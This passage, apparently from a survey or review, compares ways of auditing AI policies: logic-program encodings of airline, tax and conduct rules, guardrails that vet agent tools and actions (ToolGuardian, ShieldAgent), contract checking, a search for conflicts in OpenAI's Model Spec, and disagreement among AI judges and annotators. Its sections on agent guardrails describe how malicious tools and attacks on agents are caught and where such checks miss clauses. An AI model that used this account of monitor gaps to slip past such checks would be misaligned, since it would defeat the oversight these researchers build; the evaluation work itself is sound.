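Claude's instructions for the first step are to use default negation wherever the policy implies a default outcome. Claude therefore decides who bears the burden of proof when a fact is missing. Nair and colleagues write that the program yields "the most likely outcomes" when a query is incomplete, but default negation doesn't estimate likelihood. They also suggest asking the user for missing facts, which would be safer for an untested capability.

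### Results in four domains

Three of the four sets of cases come from the benchmark *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024). They cover airline fees (300 cases), US income tax (300), and basketball trades and signings under the NBA's salary rules (216). The fourth set has 300 workplace messages to classify as safe or unsafe under a conduct policy.

As a baseline, Nair and colleagues gave the extraction models the whole policy in a prompt and asked for the answer directly. In most domains they did this both with and without a worked example. To test robustness, they reworded every query in six ways, such as adding misleading context or a frustrated tone, and measured how many of the new versions the system answered correctly. The table gives the range of results. The three larger models are GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the small one is Granite-4.1 8B.

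| Domain | Accuracy, prompt only, all four models | Accuracy with logic, three larger models | Accuracy with logic, small model | Robustness, prompt only, all four models | Robustness with logic, three larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 0.01–0.38 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.61 | 0.00–0.27 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Income tax | 0.00–0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.24–0.29 |
| NBA transactions | 0.12–0.39 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13–0.39 | 0.46–0.48 |
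| Workplace conduct | 0.95–0.96 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.93–0.94 |

The gain on airline fees is large, but the baselines are weak. Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted the policy in the logic system, while much smaller models interpreted it in the prompt-only runs. No run had Claude Opus 4.7 answer the queries directly, so some of the gain may come from using a more capable model to interpret the policy.

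In a second baseline, a model writes a new program for each case. Nair and colleagues took its airline accuracies, which range from 0% to 40%, from the benchmark *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026). Those figures are for 80 especially hard cases and models given no example programs. With examples, OpenAI's o3 reached 90.8% on the same 80 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 85.8%. The logic system's advantage over this method is therefore probably much smaller than it appears in the comparison.

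The system uses fewer tokens (word fragments) than the prompt when the policy is long. It used about 1,200 per airline query, compared with 11,700 for the prompt without an example, because the extraction model reads only the schema. For the short conduct policy, it used about twice as many tokens as the prompt.

### Choosing the free bag

The airline program had one answer set in 206 cases, two in 64 and three in 30. Nair and colleagues explain that when a passenger checks several bags of different weights, it can be unclear which one travels free. Suppose, with invented prices, that a ticket includes one free bag of up to 70 pounds. Any other bag costs $40, plus $100 if it weighs more than 50 pounds. A passenger with bags of 45 and 65 pounds pays $40 if the heavy bag is the free one and $140 if the light bag is. In Clingo's language, an encoder could write:

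```
{ free(B) : bag(B) } = 1.
#minimize { F : fee(F) }.
```

The first line lets the solver treat any one bag as free, which gives two answer sets. The second line keeps only those with the lowest fee. Nair and colleagues added an instruction like the second.

The policy probably does not authorise this choice. Zhou and colleagues' summary of the airline's rules covers hand luggage, the price of each checked bag, and surcharges for heavy or large bags, but has no rule about which bag is free. If the full policy has no such rule either, the researchers supplied one. Their rule is reasonable, and courts often interpret unclear consumer terms in the customer's favour, but an airline could just as reasonably apply the allowance to the first bag weighed.

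The accuracy score can't reveal the added rule about which bag is free. Zhou and colleagues computed the correct answers by turning the airline's rules into scripts, which also had to settle that question to return a single total. With GPT-OSS-120B extracting the facts, the logic system matched the scripts in all 300 cases. This shows that two groups of researchers made choices that led to the same totals, but the airline might still charge a different amount.

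Nair and colleagues don't state whether they counted the answer sets before or after applying the lowest-cost rule. If they counted before, the text may allow more than one fee for up to 94 passengers. If they counted after, each passenger's remaining answer sets give the same fee, and we don't know how many passengers' fees depended on the added rule. An auditor would need the count from before the rule was applied and the fee in each answer set.

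An encoder could add a similar line to a safety policy. In the release policy without a priority, a line that minimises delay would select the answer set with permit(m) and discard the one with deny(m). The auditor would see only the verdict that favours the company, although the text supports both verdicts. A company that wants such a tie-breaker should put it in the policy, and an auditor should also run the program without it.

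### One answer set and the wrong tax

Every tax case had exactly one answer set, so the solver reported no ambiguity. Yet 207 of the 300 totals (69%) differed from those computed by Zhou and colleagues' scripts. A single answer set therefore doesn't show that the encoder interpreted the text correctly.

The errors probably come from the program. Accuracy was 58% on the easiest problems, 28% on the next level and 7% on the hardest, which involve more tax forms. All four extraction models had identical scores, although the largest has about fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest. If misread facts had caused most of the errors, the smallest model should have done worse, as it did on airline fees. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's translation has known gaps in some domains, but they don't say which domains. A missing provision doesn't necessarily produce a second answer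 set. If the translator omits a tax credit, for example, the program computes the tax without it.

A model that reads the rules directly can do better than an incomplete program. Zhou and colleagues gave the tax rules to o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, which solved 72%, 28% and 19% of the problems at the three levels, or about 40% overall. The logic system solved 31%. On airline fees, where the program was good, o1-preview solved no more than 63% of the problems at any level.

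Zhou and colleagues found that language models often fail to apply rules that hold only under certain conditions, such as the surcharge for an overweight bag. A solver applies every rule in its program as written, but the high robustness scores don't show that the program is complete. Rewording a tax query barely changed accuracy because the same program processed every version, including the ones it answered incorrectly.

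### Objective and subjective criteria

Nair and colleagues explain why there was no systematic gain on workplace conduct by distinguishing two kinds of criteria. Objective criteria, such as the weight of a bag, depend on knowledge, while subjective criteria, such as whether a message is intended to cause harm, depend on belief. Many policies contain both.

When a policy's criteria are subjective, the model has to make the judgement as it extracts the facts. For example, the schema turns the conduct rule "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" into a true-or-false field, `contains_substance_abuse_on_duty`. Once a model has filled it in, the solver has almost nothing left to work out. In one case, Granite classified an internal reminder as unsafe because of its keywords, although the reminder was telling staff to follow the policy by not using vape pens before meetings.

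The extraction model is given only the schema, so the person or model that writes it must include any definition that should guide the judgement. If a safety framework defined "significant uplift" in three paragraphs and the schema contained only a field called `significant_uplift`, the extraction model would apply its own interpretation of the term.

Models can also extract objective facts incorrectly, but those errors are easier to correct. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as domestic, which lowered the total from $2,314 to $2,249. Anyone can fix this by looking at the ticket, whereas two reviewers may both read a message carefully and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

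However, objective criteria are not enough to make logic worthwhile. *DeonticBench* includes 30 hard yes-or-no questions about US tax law. On a score that weighs yes and no answers equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 70.0 when it answered directly and 43.9 when it wrote a program without examples. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but several other models showed the same pattern. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up statutes as needed on the benchmark's hard cases. Some results improved, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks.

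### Three other ways to divide the work

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses answer set programming to control which software tools an AI agent may use, and when. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules from policy documents and checks an agent's actions against them. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks contracts against a company's policies.

| System | Formal part | Judgement left outside the rules | Standard for a correct verdict |
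|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-as-Logic | A policy that Claude encodes as an answer set program | A model extracts the facts of each case | Scripts, trained annotators and dataset labels |
| ToolGuardian | Security rules that the researchers wrote | Analysis of each tool supplies the facts | Labels that the researchers assigned |
| ShieldAgent | Rules that GPT-4o extracts, with learned weights | Models and other tools decide whether each term applies | Labels that human annotators reviewed |
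| PolicyGuard | Company guidelines that a model turns into formulas | A model answers questions about each clause | Decisions that company staff made or verified |

ToolGuardian provides the cleanest test of the solver itself. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same structured facts to three versions of one policy: an answer set program, a set of hand-coded checks, and a prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. A typical rule rejects a tool that can both execute shell commands and access the network:

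```
deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).
```

The test set had eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. When the facts came from descriptions, system-call traces and trial runs, all three versions reached 88% accuracy, rejecting six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. They also matched the answer key in all 20 scenarios that tested whether an agent could use a tool for a given task. In one case study, an agent may query a database and may update a project on GitHub, a code-hosting site, but may not do one after the other, because records could leak.

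The solver was therefore no more accurate than the other two versions. Its advantages are that it returns the same verdict every time and that people can inspect the rules. Ravindran and Deochake point out that they designed the scenarios together with the rules and that a deterministic verdict can still be wrong. Writing the rules out mattered more than the choice of solver. When they removed the explicit rules from the language model's prompt but kept the facts, the model's score fell from 20 to 15.

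More evidence also made one verdict harder to judge. After analysing source code, the answer set program rejected a harmless terminal tool because the tool could run other programs and capture the screen. The rejection is an error according to the answer key, but the researchers call it defensible under a conservative policy, so auditors who agree on everything the tool does could still disagree about whether to admit it.

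### Rules that an action may break

ShieldAgent starts from documents such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook. GPT-4o extracts individual policies and translates them into temporal logic, which can express the order of events. It then refines the rules to make them easier to check, after which human experts may correct them. When an agent is about to act, models and other tools determine which of the rules' terms are true, and software checks each rule.

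A broken rule doesn't automatically make an action unsafe. Chen and colleagues give each rule a weight, learned from labelled examples, because treating every rule as absolute can produce many false alarms. The weighted rules assign a probability to the situation with the action and to the same situation without it. The system allows the action if

$$P(\text{with action}) - P(\text{without action}) \ge \epsilon$$

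where users choose the threshold $\epsilon$. An action that breaks a rule with a low weight may still pass. This is useful for an automatic filter, but two companies with identical rules and facts could reach different verdicts because they had trained the weights on different examples. An auditor would have to treat the weights and the threshold as part of the policy, although neither appears in its text.

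Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs of a web agent. It labelled over 90% correctly, compared with about 75% for GPT-4o with the full policy in its prompt. ShieldAgent also identified 90.1% of the broken rules, while GPT-4o identified only 31.5%, so many of GPT-4o's correct labels came without the correct reason. The attacks that produced the unsafe runs targeted policies that the researchers had already extracted, so the test would probably not cover a clause lost during extraction.

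### A company's rules for its contracts

PolicyGuard, built at Fujitsu, turns each company guideline into a formula and a list of true-or-false questions. One guideline concerns non-disclosure agreements that treat too much information as confidential. Its formula reports a problem when

$$(w \land \neg m) \lor (o \land \neg c) \lor v$$

Here $w$ means that the definition covers written information, $m$ that written information must carry a confidentiality mark, $o$ that the definition covers oral information, $c$ that someone must confirm oral information in writing, and $v$ that the contract waives marking altogether. GPT-4.1 determines from the contract whether each variable is true, and the SMT solver Z3 evaluates the formula.

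The waiver was not in the original guideline. The system added it in a step that rewrites guidelines to capture their underlying purpose. The addition is sensible, but it extends the rule, and the system's validation could easily miss an extension that went too far. Validation tests each formula on a passage that should trigger it and repairs the formula if it doesn't trigger, so a formula that triggers too often would pass.

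Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard by checking five contracts against 95 guidelines, for 475 decisions. PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of them, but calling every contract compliant with every guideline would have scored 86.5%. A better measure is F1, which combines the share of problems found with the share of reported problems that were real. PolicyGuard's F1 was 73.7, while GPT-4.1 scored 42.9 with its best prompt. On the contract with the fewest problems, fewer than half of the problems PolicyGuard reported were real.

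About half of the accuracy gain required no solver. GPT-4.1 scored 76.1% with the raw guideline and 84.4% when it also received the rule rewritten in structured English. The full system raised this to 93.4%. A company could therefore benefit from rewriting its policies this way even without using formal logic.

Malik and colleagues also describe three corrections that show where errors arise:

- One question asked whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", a condition that the guideline didn't intend. They changed the question.
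- One formula combined correct answers in a way that was too broad. They changed the formula.
- One rule worked as written, but the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that particular contract. They kept the rule and recorded an exception.

In the last case, the lawyers accepted the encoding and the facts but didn't act on the result. A safety framework that lets executives approve a release despite a crossed threshold allows the same kind of decision, and an auditor would need a record of who made it and why.

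### Whose answers count as correct

A benchmark with one correct answer per case can't measure whether human auditors agree. If a benchmark included the Codex dispute, its answer key would have to match either OpenAI's position or the Midas Project's, and a system would gain a point by giving the same answer.

The way researchers prepare the answers can also remove disagreement. For the NBA cases, Zhou and colleagues accepted only annotators who answered every problem in a trial set correctly, which excluded people who interpreted the rules differently. The researchers also merged several definitions of a team's salary into one, which made the problems easier to annotate but removed a distinction that matters in the league's real rules. Malik and colleagues had company staff produce or verify the labels, but don't report how often two reviewers independently agreed.

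PolicyGuard gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97.0% of the decisions, which is the closest these benchmarks come to measuring whether separate encodings of a policy agree. But all ten runs used the same encoding. A system built on another team's encoding of the same guidelines might be just as consistent and still give different verdicts.

A direct test would need several auditors to judge the same cases independently. Half could receive only the policy text, and the other half the text with its encoding and a solver. The researchers would then compare how often verdicts differ within each group. The cases would have to include missing facts and disputed terms, and the auditors would have to extract the facts themselves, since otherwise the solver would give everyone in its group the same verdict.

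## Audits of policies left in natural language

An auditor can look for defects in the policy text itself, without translating it into a formal language. Researchers have done this with OpenAI's Model Spec and with the rulebooks that benchmarks give to customer-service agents. A language model or a human reader checks the policy instead of a solver. This avoids encoding errors, but two readers can still disagree about the same sentence, and several of these studies measured how often they did.

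### How the Model Spec ranks its rules

OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that the overall goals in its Model Spec are "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios". The document therefore includes a chain of command, which gives each section one of five authority levels. From highest to lowest, these are root, system, developer (someone who builds a product on the model), user and guideline. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

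OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples of conflict between a user's request and a policy. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard safety rule outranks the request. If a user asks the model to mock him, the request generally outranks the policy against abuse, which has lower authority. Neither users nor developers can override root and system rules. Most other rules are defaults that users or developers can change.

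The chain of command works like the priority that the company added to its release policy. It resolves conflicts between levels, but two rules at the same level can still require incompatible actions.

### VeriSpec

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched the August 2026 edition for such conflicts. Their system, VeriSpec, keeps the rules in English and works in four steps:

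1. Claude Code, a programming agent, marks every statement that prescribes behaviour. OpenAI had already marked 279 places, and the agent added 126.
2. The agent turns each of these 405 statements into a rule with an authority level, a condition and a required behaviour. It links the rule to the examples, exceptions and definitions needed to interpret it.
3. The system groups rules that have the same level and related topics into 32 units of 5 to 26 rules.
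4. Claude Opus 5 examines each unit five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a concrete situation, argue that no response satisfies both rules, and argue that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

Of the 405 rules, 190 are root rules, 108 are guidelines, 87 are user rules, 15 are system rules and 5 are developer rules. By this count, non-overridable rules make up half the total, although OpenAI calls them a relatively small set. The count includes permissions, so not all of these rules restrict the model.

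Suppose rule $i$ has authority level $A_i$, condition $P_i$ and required behaviour $Q_i$, and $C_{ij}$ is the combined context of rules $i$ and $j$. The two rules are inconsistent if

$$\exists s:\; A_i = A_j \,\land\, P_i(s, C_{ij}) \,\land\, P_j(s, C_{ij}) \,\land\, \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s, C_{ij}),\, Q_j(s, C_{ij})\big).$$

The formula means that there is a possible situation $s$ in which both rules apply at the same level and no response can satisfy both. A language model, rather than a solver, judges whether each part holds. The definition excludes cases where the chain of command gives a clear answer that OpenAI never intended.

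VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts. Two reviewers examined each one separately, discussed any disagreements, and accepted five. Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods that used the same model and also ran five times:

| Text the model received | Evidence required for a report | Conflicts reported | Conflicts validated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, searched by an agent | no | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
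| Whole document in one prompt | no | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| One section at a time | yes | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by section | yes | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by topic | no | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by topic (VeriSpec) | yes | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Grouping by topic helped because conflicting rules are often in different sections. Requiring evidence removed most false alarms, which typically came from overlooking an exception or example elsewhere in the text. The costs do not include the reviewers' time, so the method with 221 reports would be far more expensive in practice.

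VeriSpec's results may not be very repeatable. The runs produced a total of 17 reports of 13 different conflicts, so at least nine conflicts were reported only once. Xie and colleagues write that the number of new conflicts levelled off by the fifth run, but they stopped there, and another run might well have found more. A solver would find the same conflicts in a fixed encoding every time and could prove that none remained.

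The team sent all five validated conflicts to OpenAI, whose Model Spec developers responded positively and began internal discussions. In one conflict, the Model Spec requires the assistant to respect local law and to disclose any omissions the law requires, but a local law could forbid that disclosure. In another, a developer wants only a translation of the false sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which a program will process. One rule requires output without comment, and another requires the assistant to point out false premises. A third arises when a user requests a fictional speech in favour of slavery. The assistant should state that violations of human rights are wrong, but also help with fiction without imposing a viewpoint.

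The fourth case doesn't fit the researchers' own definition. A mother who has put her child at risk asks the assistant to tell her that she isn't a bad mother. One passage says the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness, and another rules out flattery. Xie and colleagues explain that the first permits the reassurance and the second forbids it. But an assistant that withholds the reassurance satisfies both passages.

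### Adding comments to broken code

In the fifth validated conflict, a user supplies a program with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in return. Under one rule, the assistant should change only what the user asked it to change. Under the other, "generated code for functional use should typically be executable with no syntax errors". The assistant can either fix the error, which the user did not request, or return code that does not run. It could mention the error in a comment, but the program would still fail.

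Xie and colleagues count this as a conflict because nothing in the text ranks the two rules. An encoder could write them for a task T as follows, where `repair` means that the assistant fixes the error:

```
-repair(T) :- transform(T).
repair(T) :- runnable(T), broken(T).
```

Both rules are strict here. To turn the second into a default, the encoder adds "not -repair(T)" to its conditions, and to turn the first into one, she adds "not repair(T)". For a task that meets all three conditions, the outcome depends on which rules she treats as defaults:

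| Encoding | Answer sets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules strict | 0 | The rules contradict each other |
| Only the rule about runnable code is a default | 1 | The assistant leaves the error |
| Both rules are defaults | 2 | One answer set for each choice |

The word "typically" supports the middle row, where the Model Spec contains no conflict because the rule about runnable code allows exceptions and this is one of them. A reader could object that "typically" covers things like deliberately incomplete sketches and was never meant to excuse returning a broken program. The encoding shows that the disagreement depends on this word, but OpenAI would have to say which reading it meant.

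### Does formal logic flatten the text?

Xie and colleagues chose not to formalise the Model Spec because they believe translation would lose too much of its meaning. The document distinguishes "may", "should" and "must", and relies on permissions, defaults, exceptions and soft obligations. They argue that formal languages blur these distinctions, that automatic translators make errors with such words, and that translating a whole specification by hand takes a lot of expert work.

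The argument is too broad, because answer set programming can express defaults, exceptions and priorities directly. Policy languages such as AOPL also distinguish a permission from a duty, which would have helped with the mother's request for reassurance. Someone encoding the chain of command could use "prefer" statements or the numbered levels of weak constraints. Xie and colleagues support their claim partly by citing the paper on Catala, a language built to preserve the defaults and exceptions of statutes.

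The objection is stronger for "should". A weak constraint can represent a duty that other considerations can override, but it needs a weight or a level, and the Model Spec doesn't specify how much one "should" counts against another at the same level. "Typically" causes a similar problem, since an encoder has to list the exceptions and the text may list none. The Model Spec also gives guidance through worked examples. An encoder can check that the rules give the right verdict on an example, but the solver can't determine how far the example extends to similar cases. OpenAI also asks the model to follow the "letter and spirit" of higher-ranking instructions, while a program contains only what someone has written into it.

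VeriSpec also involves some translation. When Claude Code splits a sentence into a condition and a required behaviour, it has to decide what the sentence requires and when. Automatic checks confirmed that every marked statement had a rule and that every rule was still linked to its source, but they can't detect whether a rule changed the meaning of its source. The verifier does at least receive the context alongside each rule.

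None of the five alternatives in the comparison uses a formal encoding, so the results don't show whether a solver would have done better or worse than VeriSpec. It is unclear whether anyone else has tried both methods on the same behaviour specification. To combine the two methods, a language model could search the full text for suspicious pairs, and a person could then encode only those pairs.

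### Three models judge the same responses

Readers can disagree about whether a response complies with a specification even when the specification contains no contradictions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to trade off two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from twelve models.

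For the compliance test, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the complete Model Spec and judged answers from five OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

These percentages look better than they are, because judges who flagged answers at random would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

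$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average agreement between pairs of judges and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The three judges flagged about 40% of answers on average. Two judges flagging answers at random at that rate would both flag 16% and both pass 36%, so they would agree on 52%. The actual average agreement was 72%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which matches the value Zhang and colleagues report. This is less than halfway between chance agreement, which has a kappa of 0, and complete agreement, which has a kappa of 1.

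In one case, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change that still prepares the children for college. The model gives a detailed outline that omits both topics. o3 found this compliant because the curriculum contains no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because the Model Spec calls for factual accuracy and emphasises the positions with the strongest scientific support. Although the judges agree about what the answer contains, they disagree about whether accuracy covers omissions. If the rule were written as a logic program, they would give the solver different facts.

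Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the text, not to mistakes. The kappa doesn't describe ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. o3 also judged some of its own answers. More recent models might agree more often.

The measured failure rate also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Among the scenarios on which the OpenAI models differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% if a majority of judges had to flag each answer, but in 49.4% if one judge was enough. A company could therefore report a failure rate about one-fifth as high just by choosing the majority standard.

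Zhang and colleagues treat a scenario where every model fails as a sign that the specification is defective. Such failures were much rarer, at 0.7%, where the models' answers were similar. Xie and colleagues object that this evidence is indirect. Models may differ because of their training or ability, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which edition of the Model Spec shaped which model. A real defect also goes undetected if all the models happen to resolve it the same way.

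### Gaps in the rules for airline agents

Short operating policies have gaps, as broad behaviour specifications do. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests to an airline and a shop. Cao first examined each clause without looking at any agent's behaviour, asking whether it covered the situation, dealt with edge cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. The audit found 17 gaps, 15 of them in the airline policy.

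| Kind of gap | Example from the airline policy | Found in both policies |
|---|---|---|
| No clause covers the situation | Cancelling and rebooking to obtain a change that the policy bars | 4 |
| A clause omits an edge case | Compensation for a delay when the passenger keeps the booking | 6 |
| Two clear clauses contradict each other | None confirmed | 0 |
| A rule depends on an undefined concept | Whether "within the last 24 hrs" includes exactly 24 hours | 4 |
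| The policy doesn't say whether rules can apply in sequence | Upgrading a ticket and then changing the flight | 3 |

None of the 17 is a plain contradiction, so a conflict search like VeriSpec's could easily have missed them. A check for actions that a policy neither permits nor forbids, like the one for AOPL, would suit the first row better.

Cao then looked at 12 attempts at each task, four each by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks:

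| Task | Open question | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Does compensation require a changed or cancelled booking? | 0/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 |
| 27 | The same | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| 5 | Must the agent check every ground for compensation? | 4/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 13 | May the agent cancel and rebook instead of modifying? | 2/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| 29 | The same | 0/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| 32 | Does an upgrade make a basic ticket changeable? | 1/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
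| 45 | The same | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Average, affected tasks | | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Average, other tasks | | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |

In task 27, an agent may offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The official answer was to issue a $150 certificate without changing the reservation. In one attempt, GPT-5 read the clause as requiring a change, so it changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate. It scored zero because the changed flights did not match the official result.

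Cao concludes that ambiguity lowered the scores, especially for the strongest model, but the scores alone overstate this effect. Cao confirmed gaps only on tasks where at least one attempt had failed, and this selection by itself lowers the average for the affected group. Some failures also had other causes. All four of Kimi's attempts at task 2 ended in technical errors or missing data before reaching the question of compensation, and in task 5 Mistral twice accepted a passenger's false claim to gold membership. The examples of agents acting on different readings of one clause are better evidence than the averages.

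### Opposite answers under one clause

Tasks 32 and 45 both depend on two sentences of the airline policy. One states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the other that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". An agent could therefore upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight, but the policy doesn't specify whether the ticket still counts as basic economy after the upgrade. The official answer accepted this two-step route in task 32 but required a refusal in task 45.

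An encoder would have to settle this, because she has to attach a time to the ticket's cabin class. If the class at booking counts, she writes the first rule below, and if the current class counts, the second:

```
-modify(R,T) :- cabin(R,basic,0), time(T).
-modify(R,T) :- cabin(R,basic,T).
```

The rules give the same verdict until someone upgrades a basic ticket.

A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven affected ones. It left the policy unchanged and altered the instructions for the simulated customers or the official answers. In task 32 the customer now asks for an upgrade followed by a change of flight, while in task 45 he refuses any upgrade. Cao describes these as opposite positions on the same clause, which slightly overstates the conflict. A policy that allows the two-step route to customers who request it, as Cao's proposed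 amendment does, would fit both answers. The revisions still don't settle how to handle a customer who would accept an upgrade if the agent suggested one, though adding one sentence to the policy would settle the question for every customer.

### Why the shop's gaps did no harm

The shop's policy has two gaps, but neither affected any of its 114 tasks. The policy lets agents call the tools for exchanging or modifying an order only once per order, but does not specify whether a failed call counts. It also leaves unclear what may happen to an order after a modification. Modifying an order changes its status, and the software then rejects further changes, so the agent cannot act on a different reading.

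The shop's tools contain 32 checks of this kind and the airline's contain 18. The airline policy includes a warning to agents that the software does not check whether a passenger qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. Cao suggests that gaps cause trouble when a policy is too complex for its tools to enforce. He cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of enforcement, because he compares only two policies and the simpler one is also better enforced.

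The programmers who wrote the checks chose one reading of the shop's policy, but the text of the policy is no clearer. An auditor who compares the agents' actions with the text alone could still interpret the policy differently.

### Inferring the policy an annotator applies

Developers often pay people, or use language models, to label responses as safe or unsafe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) use these labels to infer which rules each annotator is actually applying. Their method records which concepts a text contains, such as ammunition or a particular drug, then finds a short list of rules that reproduces the annotator's labels. In one version, a text is unsafe if it contains every concept in at least one rule, so the list resembles a small logic program. Auditors can then compare two annotators' lists line by line.

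Five language models labelled responses about drugs and weapons from a public dataset, and pairs of them disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. The dataset has no detailed guidelines, so this measures how differently the models apply the word "safe" when given little guidance. In a controlled test, the researchers told one annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules showed the difference. But for the five ordinary annotators, the rule lists reproduced only 71–83% of the labels. These errors are about as common as the disagreements the lists are supposed to explain, so a small difference between two lists may not reflect a real difference between the annotators.

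The researchers also examined 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, instead of judging only the model's reply. Others considered it unsafe for a model to change the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions left unclear. Better training would help raters who misunderstood the task, but resolving the disagreement about changing the subject requires a clearer policy. A third kind of disagreement comes from different values, and clarifying the policy then means choosing whose values it follows. Oesterling and colleagues use their method to diagnose disagreement and do not report that acting on the diagnoses made annotators agree more.

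### Longer definitions

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) measures the effect of a clearer text. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents containing decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment document is over 300 lines long. Whenever models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, an AI system traced the disagreement to a section of the document and proposed an amendment for a person to approve.

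The researchers tested the definitions on conversations they had not used for these amendments. With the short definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long definition, they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold reduction. This was the largest reduction in 30 such comparisons. The smallest was about 1.5-fold, and the median was a little over fivefold.

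Raw disagreement can also fall because a definition is narrower, since one that excludes almost everything will produce almost perfect agreement. Much of the improvement came from exclusions, such as fiction without a real target. Under the long definition, as few as 16 conversations in the sample counted as harassment. A measure such as kappa would have helped distinguish better understanding from a narrower category. Cisco has not released the definitions, so outsiders can't test them.

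Human annotators benefited less than language models from detailed definitions. Given the long definition of non-violent crime, three annotators were not unanimous on 30.1% of 392 test prompts about harmful behaviour, compared with 8.4% for three language models. The annotators often assigned a prompt to a related category instead of applying the definition they had been given. For harassment, the rates were closer, at 4.3% for the annotators and 3.8% for the models.

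The long definitions also created new disputes. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times, and in most of the cases Berlin and Swanda checked, each model cited a different provision of the same document. The documents specify how cautious to be, with settings such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted these settings differently.

### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

Courts limit such disputes with rules of interpretation. He et al. tested whether this approach works for AI principles. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal practice. One is to interpret a rule narrowly, by its text, and another is to interpret it broadly, by its purpose. The other ten are canons, the guidelines that judges use for particular kinds of wording.

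He and colleagues first had five open models judge real chatbot conversations against 56 principles adapted from an early Claude constitution. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The researchers then took the five principles with the most disagreement and told all the models to use the same interpretive strategy. Disagreement on all five was at or near its highest without such an instruction, but some principles responded to more strategies than others. Most strategies reduced disagreement about the principle that a response should make few assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the principle that it should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". A company that adopted one strategy for its whole policy might therefore gain little consistency on some rules.

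Rewriting the principles had a larger measured effect. For this test, one model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each strategy, and a second model revised the principle to make the verdicts more alike. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p_y$ of the judgements give verdict $y$, then

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y.$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenter gives about 0.41. These are the averages over 5,000 conversations:

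| Original principle: the response must | Revised principle: the response must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
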